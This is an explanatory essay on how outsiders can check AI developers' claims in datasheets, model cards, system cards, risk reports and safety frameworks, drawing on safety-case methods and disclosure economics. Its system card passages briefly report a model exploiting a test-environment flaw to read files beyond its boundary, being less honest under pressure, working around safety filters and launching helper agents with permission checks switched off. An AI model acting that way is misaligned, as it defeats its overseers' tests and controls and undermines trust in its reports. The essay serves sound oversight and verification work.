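# Checking AI developers' claims: verification mechanisms and the limits of self-reported documentation

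## Developers' documents and the 2020 case for checkable claims

Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models publish documents that typically describe what a model is for, how the company trained it, which tests the company ran and how the model performed. In recent years some companies have added an argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. Customers, researchers and regulators rely on these documents because they seldom have another source. The company that built the model writes the document, chooses the tests and decides what to include.

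Verification in this field means checking from outside whether a developer's account is accurate and complete. The people who work on it borrow from financial auditing, computer security, cryptography and arms control. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) set out an early, broad list of methods, and much of the later work takes up one or another of them.

### What developers write about their models

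Developers' documentation began with the datasets that models learn from. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that whoever builds a dataset should write a datasheet for it, as manufacturers do for electronic components. Their template has seven groups of questions, on the dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions include who paid for the dataset, what errors it contains, whether someone could identify individual people in it, and whether those people consented. The datasheet is mainly for developers deciding whether to train on the data, but Gebru and her co-authors also had in mind policymakers and the people whose data others had collected. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and advised against automating the process, because they wanted the dataset's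 creator to stop and think. They did not intend a datasheet as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition".

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to trained models. It proposed that developers write a model card of one or two pages for readers ranging from engineers choosing a model to people affected by its decisions. The card would have nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Its main content is test results reported separately for different groups of people. In one worked example, when a smile detector labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden. In the other, a card for a classifier of toxic comments,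 the training data section contains only a note that the data are proprietary and a brief description of where they came from.

Mitchell and colleagues were as frank about accuracy as the inventors of the datasheet. They warned that a model card is only as good as the integrity of whoever writes it, and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent them from misleading readers, whether intentionally or not. They recommended using third-party audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards. Datasheets and model cards still caught on. According to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), each proposal has more than 2,000 citations, and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, has adopted model cards.

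The short card has since grown to the length of a book. A system card is a developer's description of a model, or of the product built on it, with its tests and known limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has a five-page contents list whose entries run to page 210. It reports tests in seven areas, including help with biological weapons, honesty and coding ability. The two products have identical weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model computes, but different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 blocks fewer and is available to vetted people and organisations. A sentence about "the model" can therefore be true of one product and false of the other, so Anthropic has to note which product it examined in each test.

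Anthropic ran most of those tests in-house and brought in outside evaluators for some. It reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's recent models, and that an outside tester caught it exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files beyond the boundary. Anthropic deserves some credit for including these findings, which pure advertising would omit, but they give readers no way to judge what else is missing.

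A risk report is a different sort of document, because it is an argument. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company assessed the catastrophic risk from all its models together, including those it runs only internally. It took four dangers in turn:

- sabotage by an AI model that an organisation relies on;
- automated research that speeds up technology dangerously;
- known chemical and biological weapons;
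- new ones.

For each risk, Anthropic described how the harm could occur, what its models can do, what protections it has, and how much risk it thinks remains. It rated the first three risks "very low", adding "but not negligible" for sabotage and known weapons, and rated new weapons "low" with substantial uncertainty. From this it concluded that its work to date passes a cost-benefit test for society. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and plans to publish a risk report every three to six months.

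The public versions of these reports omit some text. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic redacted text that it thought would help people misuse its models or would expose commercial secrets. It showed the full version to an internal review team and to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The contents page of the February 2026 report lists an appendix titled only "Appendix redacted".

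The next edition, published in August, ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In it, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model acts on goals its makers did not intend, from very low to low. It also disclosed an eleven-month lapse, from May 2025 to April 2026, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In February, during the lapse, the company had listed real-time filters first among its protections against known biological weapons. Anthropic was candid in disclosing the lapse, but the episode is also a reason not to rely on that candour, because readers of the February report learned of the lapse only six months later, and from the company itself.

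Some of these documents are now written to meet legal requirements. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it assesses and limits the most serious dangers. Anthropic says the framework is meant to satisfy rules including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Datasheets, model cards, system cards, risk reports and compliance frameworks are all self-reported documentation, which means any account a developer gives of its own model or how the model was made, whether voluntary or required.

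### The 2020 report

When Brundage and his co-authors began their work, more than 80 AI organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, had published statements of principles. Brundage and his colleagues objected that such principles are not binding, that it is often unclear what actions follow from them, and that people outside a company can rarely tell whether it keeps to them. Critics had started to speak of "ethics washing". Brundage and his colleagues drew a comparison with aviation, where passengers are willing to board an aircraft because engineers, inspectors, laws and institutions help ensure its safety, and the manufacturer's publicity has little influence.

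The project started in April 2019 with a workshop in San Francisco, where 35 people from universities, company laboratories and civil society discussed trust in AI development. A year of writing followed. The authors narrowed the subject from trust in general to claims that somebody could check, partly because outside reviewers pressed them to. They also admitted that their choice of mechanisms depended partly on who was involved, because they concentrated on those they knew well and for which the workshop had found a useful next step.

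The finished report has 59 authors from 30 institutions. Brundage worked at OpenAI, and other authors at Google and Intel, so people inside the industry helped write the case for inspecting it, which may explain the tone. Two of the five lead authors worked at CSER, a Cambridge centre. One of them, Haydn Belfield, said in CSER's announcement, *Leading researchers co-author unique report proposing ten mechanisms*, that almost all developers want to act responsibly but had lacked concrete things to do. The announcement calls the mechanisms voluntary. A developer with something to hide has little reason to adopt them, but a published list at least lets customers and legislators ask for something specific.

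Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a statement that could turn out to be false and for which people can bring evidence and arguments about how likely it is to be true. They do not require "formal verification", which in computer science means a mathematical demonstration that a system meets its specification, because most claims about AI development can only be more or less probable. Their examples range from the statement that a developer's cloud services are secure, which a specialist could challenge, to a promise to act broadly in line with society's interests, which is compatible with almost any conduct.

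Outsiders may be unable to check a claim even when it is precise. In the September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that monitoring of its internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters, or launching helper agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. That figure could be wrong, but the logs behind it belong to Anthropic, so outsiders can only rely on the company's word until someone independent sees them.

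The 2020 report also defines "trust" narrowly. One party trusts another when it gains confidence in the other's claims from evidence about those claims or related ones, and a developer is trustworthy if it routinely supplies enough of that evidence. The authors accept that the everyday word also covers the developer's values, whether it consults the people its systems affect, and whether those people have any recourse. Under the narrow definition, a company could document a harmful practice impeccably and count as trustworthy. The advantage of the definition is that trust can rise and fall with the evidence. The authors feared that people would otherwise accept or reject AI blindly.

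The 2020 case for checkable claims also concerned competition. A developer that suspects its rivals of skimping on safety is under pressure to skimp too. If developers could check each other's claims, some of that pressure would go away.

The report groups ten mechanisms under three headings: institutions (people and their incentives), software (the AI systems) and hardware (the physical computers). Each entry begins with a problem.

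| Heading | Mechanism | Problem it was meant to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | Outsiders cannot see how a company develops AI, so they cannot verify what it claims |
| Institutions | Red team exercises | Developers struggle to foresee flaws that an attacker might exploit |
| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | People outside a company have little incentive, and no formal route, to find and report problems |
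| Institutions | Sharing of AI incidents | A company that reports its failures alone bears the cost alone, so few do |
| Software | Audit trails | Nobody keeps a traceable log of how a system was designed, built and run |
| Software | Interpretability | Models give answers without visible reasons, and experts disagree on what would count as an explanation |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Techniques exist, but there are no common standards for judging them and most developers lack the skills |
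| Hardware | Secure hardware | Ordinary chips offer protected areas for code and data; specialised AI chips did not |
| Hardware | High-precision compute measurement | Without a standard measure, statements about computing power are hard to compare or check |
| Hardware | Computing power for academia | University researchers cannot afford to test claims about the largest systems |

The ten mechanisms do different jobs. An auditor tests a developer's claim directly. An audit trail gives the auditor records to examine, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* compares it to an aircraft's flight recorder. In a red team exercise, people act as attackers and search a system for weaknesses. This produces evidence that the developer looked for problems, provided outsiders can tell that the exercise was serious. Privacy-preserving methods mainly protect the people whose data a model learns from, but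 they can also help with checking. With encrypted computation, a developer might let an auditor work on a sensitive model without handing it over in readable form.

When OpenAI announced the report, it promised to look at adopting several of the mechanisms. It did not name the mechanisms or set a date, so it would be hard to show that the company had broken this promise.

Brundage and his co-authors wrote that some important claims cannot be verified, and that even a full set of mechanisms would leave three difficulties. First, narrow claims are easier to check than broad ones, but the public mostly cares about the broad ones. A score on one safety test, for example, is easier to check than the claim that a system is safe. Second, claims that can be checked may still go unchecked. Third, a community that proves a developer wrong may lack the power to make it change course. For these reasons,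 Brundage and his colleagues held that regulation would still have to make developers produce evidence and to limit uses of AI for which society lacks adequate safeguards. They also held that private audits should complement government regulation, not replace it. The trade-off between breadth and checkability is most severe for risk reports, which developers had not yet started writing in 2020, because the conclusion of such a report, that the overall risk is low, is about as broad as a claim can be.

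### What a tester can see of a model

How well anyone can check a claim about a model depends on how much of the model they can reach. A toy example gives the terms. Suppose a lender uses a small model to decide on loans. It takes an applicant's income *i* and debt *d*, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and a number *p* that is 1 if the applicant lives in a certain district and 0 otherwise. From these it computes two intermediate values and a score:

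- *a* = *i* − *d*
- *b* = *d* + 2*p* − 4, or 0 if that comes out negative
- score = *a* − 3*b*

It approves anyone whose score is above 0. The fixed numbers in the formulas, such as the 2 in front of *p*, are the model's **weights**. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every applicant. The values *a* and *b* are **activations**, which the model computes afresh for each input.

Suppose the lender writes in its model card that the district plays no part in decisions. A tester with **black-box access** can only send the model applications and read its answers. If she switches the district for an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 1, *b* stays at 0 and the model approves both applications. She could try a thousand applicants with debts of 2 or less and never see a difference. But the claim fails when this applicant's debt is 3. Outside the district, the score is 2 and the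 model approves the loan, but inside it *b* rises to 1, the score drops to −1, and the model refuses.

**White-box access** is the ability to examine a model's weights and activations, and sometimes to modify them. A tester with this access can tell from the 2 in front of *p* that the district can matter, and can work out for whom. She can also set the 2 to 0, rerun the refused application and see the model approve it.

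Large language models have billions of unlabelled weights, so a tester with white-box access can read the numbers without knowing what they mean. Interpretability research tries to work out their meaning. The form of access still matters for models this large. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that a tester who runs a copy of a model on her own machines may find problems that remote queries miss. A tester with black-box access also queries a product rather than the model alone. Fable 5.1, for example, has safeguards in addition to the weights it shares with Mythos 5.1. In the system card for the two, Anthropic describes its own white-box analyses over several pages, but ordinary customers cannot repeat them because they have only black-box access.

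## Turning a sentence in a document into claims that can be tested

A short sentence in a system card can contain half a dozen claims, most of which need different evidence. The first step in checking it is therefore to write the claims out separately. Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries have a method for this, and the 2020 report drew on it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The method, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, has three elements. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a system. Evidence is something a checker can examine, such as a test result or a design record. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. Most interesting claims are too broad for any one piece of evidence, so the engineer splits the top claim into sub-claims, and splits those further if necessary, until each is narrow enough to support directly. In an appendix,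 Brundage and colleagues credit this tradition as an inspiration and define its terms. They call a claim made without justification an assumption, which is a useful label for the places where readers have only the developer's word.

When the top claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting, the finished document is called a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and makers of cars and aircraft also use them. In some industries, regulators grant a safety certificate only if the argument satisfies them.

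AI companies have started to adopt safety cases, at different stages of development. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a model with certain dangerous capabilities would go on general release only if a corporate governance body had approved its safety case. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to a safety case for models that reach a "critical capability level", the point at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI has called for safety documentation earlier, during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to Bu Shuqing's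 Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone who did not write the case must look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report, each senior reviewer can veto the run, and auditors must get enough access to check the case.

The method does not transfer neatly to AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers traditionally specify what a system will do and then build it, whereas AI developers discover much of what a model can do after training it. When a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may also update the model without notice, leaving the company with a safety case for a system that no longer exists. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, is unsure how much formal structure suits AI safety cases.

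Feakins and his co-authors make a different complaint, that AI researchers have taken the name of the safety case but left out much of the practice. The argument that an aircraft is safe rests on decisions engineers made throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of it. AI safety cases tend to argue after the fact that a finished model is safe because nobody found it doing anything dangerous. Feakins and his co-authors fear that this could become "paper safety", safety engineers' term for an exercise in approving a decision that management has already made. Their own sample case requires evidence about biological weapons from training, release and the period after release. The complaint is fair, but outsiders who read a developer's documents usually have to start with this kind of after-the-fact sentence.

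### One sentence, six claims

Suppose a developer writes, "Before release we tested this model, and it stayed below our threshold for serious help with biological weapons." This reasoning is common. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls it an **inability argument**, meaning that the model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. The paper also predicted that developers would use such arguments first, and that the arguments would stop working once models crossed the thresholds. Google's framework covers both stages. Google deems a model below every threshold acceptable without further argument, so a sentence like this one can spare a developer from writing a safety case.

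The sentence gives a reader good reason to think the released model is harmless in this respect only if six things are true.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the released one | Digital fingerprints of both sets of weights; a log of later changes | The developer |
| The tests measure the danger | The questions, the scoring rules and an account of how an attack would proceed | The developer, or the firm that wrote the test |
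| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Prompts, tools, number of attempts, and which safeguards were on | Whoever ran the tests |
| The developer reports all the results | A complete log of test runs, and a plan that predates them | The developer; outside testers for their own runs |
| The threshold is sensible | The reasons for choosing it; human experts' scores on the same tests | The developer, the test's makers and independent biosecurity specialists |
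| The release decision followed the rule | The rule as it stood that day; minutes and sign-offs | The developer's management |

A claim about "this model" may not apply to the version customers use, because developers often keep adjusting a model after testing it. Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it means customers may be using a version that was judged safe based on tests of its predecessor. Comparing the fingerprints of the tested and released versions would show whether they are the same, provided outsiders had some way to trust the fingerprints.

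The format of a test's questions can affect whether it measures the danger. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test in OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI asked the model to pick one correct answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. OpenAI disclosed which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so nobody need have acted in bad faith.

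A test can also be too hard. If a developer wants to show that a model lacks an ability, a very difficult test can falsely reassure them, because the model will fail even if it has some of that ability. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, include this problem in a checklist of doubts for developers to raise against their own arguments. They also warn about words that change meaning between the test and the conclusion. For example, "help" might mean a correct answer to a laboratory question in the test, but a materially better chance of building a weapon in the conclusion.

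The sub-claim about full ability is hard to test because failing to get dangerous help from a model doesn't show that nobody could. Google concedes in its framework that other people may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than Google puts into assessing the risk. A reader would therefore want to know how hard the testers tried. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and others, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Reed and colleagues used it to check the spring 2025 reports for o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three fully described how the testers had prompted and equipped the model.

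None of them stated concretely what result would have led the developer to the opposite conclusion, which makes selective reporting easier. A developer that writes down its tests and their pass marks in advance cannot easily decide afterwards that an alarming test was badly designed and leave it out. Without such a plan, readers have no way to notice that a result is missing.

The threshold depends on judgement more than the other parts do. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores on the same six tests. Gemini beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the virology comparison favours Gemini because the experts took a harder version of the test. Most readers who saw these scores would ask where the threshold was and why,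 even though the scores do not prove that Gemini could help anyone build a weapon.

Google sets "alert thresholds" to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model trips one, Google investigates, and if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, its response may include moving the threshold. This can be reasonable, since early thresholds are partly guesswork, but "it stayed below our threshold" means less if the developer can move the threshold after seeing the score. Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that developers choose what "safe" means, which test counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and run its own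 evaluations, but Lena argues that regulators also need a public taxonomy of such choices to know what to ask about.

Minutes and sign-offs can show whether managers followed the rule when they made the release decision, but only if the rule is specific enough that a decision could clearly violate it. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The more the rule depends on such analysis, the less an outsider can learn from the company's compliance with it.

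### How likely is the whole?

Suppose a checker examines the evidence and ends up 95% confident in each of the six sub-claims. If they are independent, meaning that the truth of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all six hold is the product:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.74

A reader who would have accepted any one of the six parts on its own now has about a one-in-four chance of relying on a flawed argument. To reach 95% confidence in the whole argument, the checker would need slightly more than 99% confidence in each part. Barrett and colleagues did the same calculation for a fragment of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. The fragment had only seven components, and each needed about 99.3% confidence for the whole fragment to reach 95%. They doubted that anyone could be so sure of judgements about an uncertain future.

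The 74% is the chance that the argument is sound, and the model may be harmless even if the argument is not. For example, if the testers used the wrong version, the released one might still be incapable of helping, but the reader would no longer have this reason to think so. The argument also depends on an unstated seventh claim, that the six are enough. If the reader is 95% confident in that too, the chance drops to 70%.

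The assumption of independence is doubtful here, because the same company holds most of the evidence and the same pressures affect all of it. A developer in a rush may put too little effort into drawing out the model's abilities, test an early version and write up the results carelessly. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter style of safety case, allows multiplying the probabilities only when the sub-claims are independent. Otherwise it recommends a network model of how they depend on one another. A simpler and more cautious method, which Barrett and colleagues also tried on their fragment, is to add up the doubts. Six doubts of 5% make 30%, so the overall claim is at least 70% likely however the sub-claims are related. If all six sub-claims are true or false together, the overall claim is 95% likely, the same as any one of them.

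For an example of dependence between those limits, suppose there is a 90% chance that the developer worked carefully, in which case each sub-claim is 99% likely, and a 10% chance that it rushed, in which case each is only 59% likely. Each sub-claim is still 95% likely overall, but the chance that all six hold is now about 85%, because failures tend to occur together. This also makes a single failure much more informative. If the checker finds that one sub-claim is false, she should conclude that the developer probably rushed, and her confidence in each of the other five should fall from 95% to about 66%. If the sub-claims were independent, it would stay at 95%.

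All these percentages are only as good as the judgements behind them. Barrett and his co-authors tried using language models instead of a panel of human experts to estimate such probabilities, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily right. *Assurance 2.0* uses the arithmetic more modestly, putting in deliberately exaggerated numbers and varying them to see which sub-claims affect the result most. For a checker with limited time, knowing this is probably more useful than knowing the total.

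### Four kinds of claim

The headings that Brundage and colleagues gave their mechanisms (institutions, software and hardware) can also serve to sort claims. It helps to divide the software heading in two, since what a model does and how it does it call for different evidence. That gives four kinds of claim:

- **Behaviour**: what a model does when given certain inputs, such as refusing requests for help with nerve agents. A tester can look for counterexamples by querying it.
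- **Internal workings**: how the model arrives at its outputs. The lender's claim that an applicant's district plays no part in decisions belongs here. Queries can refute it, but confirming it for every applicant means examining the formulas.
- **Process**: what the people at the company did, such as testing before release or following their own data rules. The evidence is in records and in the memories of staff.
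- **Resources**: what physical means the company used, such as how many chips it ran and for how long.

Three of the six parts of the sentence about biological weapons are claims about process, although the sentence looks like a claim about behaviour. These parts cover the version tested, the reporting of results and the release decision, and a tester cannot settle any of them by querying the model. The threshold doesn't fit well into any of the four kinds, because it is a judgement about how much help would be dangerous in the outside world.

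### Claims of absence

Within every kind of claim, claims of completeness or absence are the hardest to establish. A developer can support "we carried out this training run" by producing the run's records. To support "we carried out no other training runs", it would have to produce records of everything its chips did and show that the records cover all the chips. Otherwise, however many accurate records it produces, an undeclared run elsewhere could still make the claim false. The developer also decides which records to keep.

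Several parts of the worked example are implicit claims that something does not exist. "The developer reports all the results" means that there are no unreported ones, and "The testers drew out the model's full ability" means that no better prompt or tool exists. Barrett and colleagues recommend writing such assumptions into the argument as explicit "completeness claims" so that somebody has to defend them, though this does not make them easier to defend. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which supplied the cyberattack argument that Barrett's team analysed, suggests that deciding how many test set-ups are enough is "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

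Statistics help a little in testing claims about a model's behaviour. If a model gave a harmful answer to one request in a thousand, a tester who sent it 3,000 random requests would have only a 5% chance of seeing none. After 3,000 harmless answers, she can be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand. But this applies only to requests like the ones she sampled, and someone trying to build a weapon would not choose requests at random. Claims about computing resources are easier to check in one respect, because they can be compared with a known total, which nobody has for the requests people might send a model. Each chip can perform only a limited number of operations per second, so a checker who knows how many chips a company has can work out how much computation they could have done and look for a gap between that and what the company declares.

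## What a developer's document can establish by itself

Most readers have only the document, so they have to judge the developer's claims and omissions by asking what the developer stood to gain from them. Economists worked out much of the logic of such judgments in the early 1980s, for sellers who know more about their goods than their customers do.

### Why silence should be bad news

Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, sellers can prove their quality at no cost, and customers pay a dollar for each point they expect. If every seller stayed silent, customers would expect 50. A seller with a quality of 80 would lose $30 by staying silent, so he discloses, as does everyone else above 50. The remaining silent sellers range from 0 to 50 and average 25. Those above 25 then disclose, which lowers the average to 12.5, and after six rounds it is below 1. Economists call this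 **unravelling**. Customers who foresee it assume the worst of any silent seller from the start, so nearly every seller discloses.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that this holds even for a monopolist with no repeat customers, who has the most to gain from misleading people. In his example, a box can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller labels it "at least six", customers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Similarly, if a developer writes in a system card that its model refused "more than 90%" of harmful requests, the safest guess is that it refused only just over 90%.

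Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman and a buyer, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". If AI companies and their readers behaved like this, nobody would need to force developers to disclose anything. But Milgrom's salesman can't lie, and his buyer can tell when he is holding something back. Readers of a system card usually can't tell whether the developer is withholding a test result, because the developer may never have run the test.

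That lets developers hide bad results by staying silent. Suppose half of all developers never ran a certain test, the other half know their model's score, and readers can't tell which is which. The untested models average 50, so readers judge silence less harshly, and the unravelling stops at about 41. Developers with scores above 41 publish them, and those with lower scores keep quiet. Even readers who understand this credit a silent developer with about 41 points, so a developer that knows its model scored 5 gains about 36 points by saying nothing. Milgrom suggested this extension of his model but did not pursue it.

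In a model of selling where the buyer can take in only some of the facts, the salesman shows the best ones. If a developer runs twenty tests and readers have patience for five, they will see the five most flattering, and should assume that the other fifteen went no better than the worst of those. A 200-page system card does not remove this limit if most people read only the summary.

People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple version of the game. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately, so much of the withholding was a sensible choice. Readers of system cards get very little such feedback, because they seldom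 find out what a developer left out.

### When nobody can check the claim

Unravelling concerns statements that someone can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies statements that nobody can check, made by a sender who can say anything without penalty or commitment. Economists now call such statements **cheap talk**. If the two sides want somewhat different things, the sender cannot credibly report exactly what he knows. He can only convey which of a few ranges the truth lies in, and he can convey less as their interests diverge.

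*Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out a version that is easy to put numbers on. Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. Readers want to estimate it correctly, while the developer wants their estimate to be 10 points too high. If readers believed exact figures, a developer whose model was at 40 would report 50. Once readers learned to subtract 10, the developer would report 60, and soon the figure would mean nothing.

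A less precise message can still be credible. The developer can report "low", meaning below 30, or "high", meaning above 30, and readers then estimate 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A developer whose model is at 30 wants readers to believe 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it has no preference between the two messages. With a worse model it prefers "low", because 65 would be too far above the estimate it wants, and with a better model it prefers "high". Readers can therefore trust the message, but "high" covers 70 points of the scale and so reveals little. If the developer wanted readers to overestimate by only 5 points, it could credibly use three messages, but if it wanted 25 or more, it could convey nothing.

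Wolitzky adds that talk can be worthless when the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is, as a developer does if it wants approval to release a model regardless. Anthropic's risk ratings, such as "very low" and "low", are coarse messages of the kind the theory predicts. Honest uncertainty would also produce coarse ratings, so a reader can't tell from the rating alone which explanation applies.

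### What developers leave out

Researchers have measured how much developers disclose, including in the short model cards on Hugging Face. Anyone can download and test a typical model there, so the conditions for unravelling are better than usual. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the site as of October 2022, when 32,111 of its 74,970 models had a card. They searched the cards for keywords belonging to each standard section. A mention of CO2, for example, counted as a section on environmental impact.

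About three-quarters of the model cards (74.3%) had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. The last two were more common among the 100 most downloaded models, where 39% of cards had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section. The limitations sections were often thin. Only 27.2% of them discussed limits of the model itself, and 30.1% discussed limits of its data.

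Users seem to have noticed these omissions, though they did not treat them as admissions of a problem. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, but this may be because developers document popular models more carefully. To test whether the cards themselves made a difference, Liang and his co-authors ran a trial. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. They compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models, and found a moderate increase.

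More recent counts show no sign that developers now write more about limitations. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 97,900 Hugging Face models and reports technical limitations for 16.7% of them and a safety risk assessment for 9.8%. It found no statements of intended use, although Liang and colleagues found many, so its method must miss some of what developers write. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller study of 100 cards, found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them, a far higher share than in the 2022 sample. These rates evidently depend heavily on which cards researchers pick and what they count. More than 80% of the cards in the smaller study had nothing on interpretability, so they didn't help readers assess claims about how a model reaches its answers.

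For the large companies, the main source is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford and other universities has published since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each item a company adequately disclosed. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then clarify or add to their disclosures, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

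| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers' search of public material | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers' search for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The fall in 2025 partly reflects harder questions. The team kept only nine of the indicators unchanged and wrote 55 new ones. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the announcement from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), gives this caveat in the text but not in the headline. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training, but it stopped doing so in 2025, even though it was among the top three scorers.

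IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only two published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. Four tested for risks before releasing their models and published the results at release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't rule out that a model had seen some of the answers.

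Sixteen of the 23 companies that the team approached did not submit a report, and one said its staff were too busy. In Grossman's model, customers would assume the worst about all sixteen. Wan and colleagues concluded that current conditions allow companies to disclose nearly everything but do not force them to disclose anything. IBM's score is good evidence that companies can disclose that much.

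All these studies measure whether documentation is complete, not whether it is accurate. One indicator in the index is whether a company has disclosed how much computing power it used for its final training run, and a false figure would satisfy it as well as a true one. A single paragraph could be more accurate than a model card with every field filled in.

### Accounts that miss what changed

Readers need a second source to check whether a statement is accurate. Such a source is public for one kind of statement, a developer's account of changes to its safety framework. In these frameworks, large developers such as Google promise to test for dangerous capabilities and to act on the results. Most of them also publish an account of what changed when they revise a framework, and readers can compare that account with the old and new versions.

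In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions by the seven developers that had issued at least two labelled versions. The developers had published accounts of eight of these revisions, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The accounts missed 64% of the changes under a strict standard, which requires an account to convey which way a commitment or group of commitments moved, and 30% under a lenient standard, which gives credit for mentioning the general area. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Under the strict standard, the accounts missed 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

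For example, Google DeepMind's framework had defined one threshold for AI that speeds up research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In 2025, DeepMind changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", dropping the multiple and the baseline years, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. DeepMind may have meant other levels, but anyone who relied on the announcement would have wrongly thought this one had become more precise.

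When OpenAI revised its framework the same year, it reduced a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in its list of changes mentioned this.

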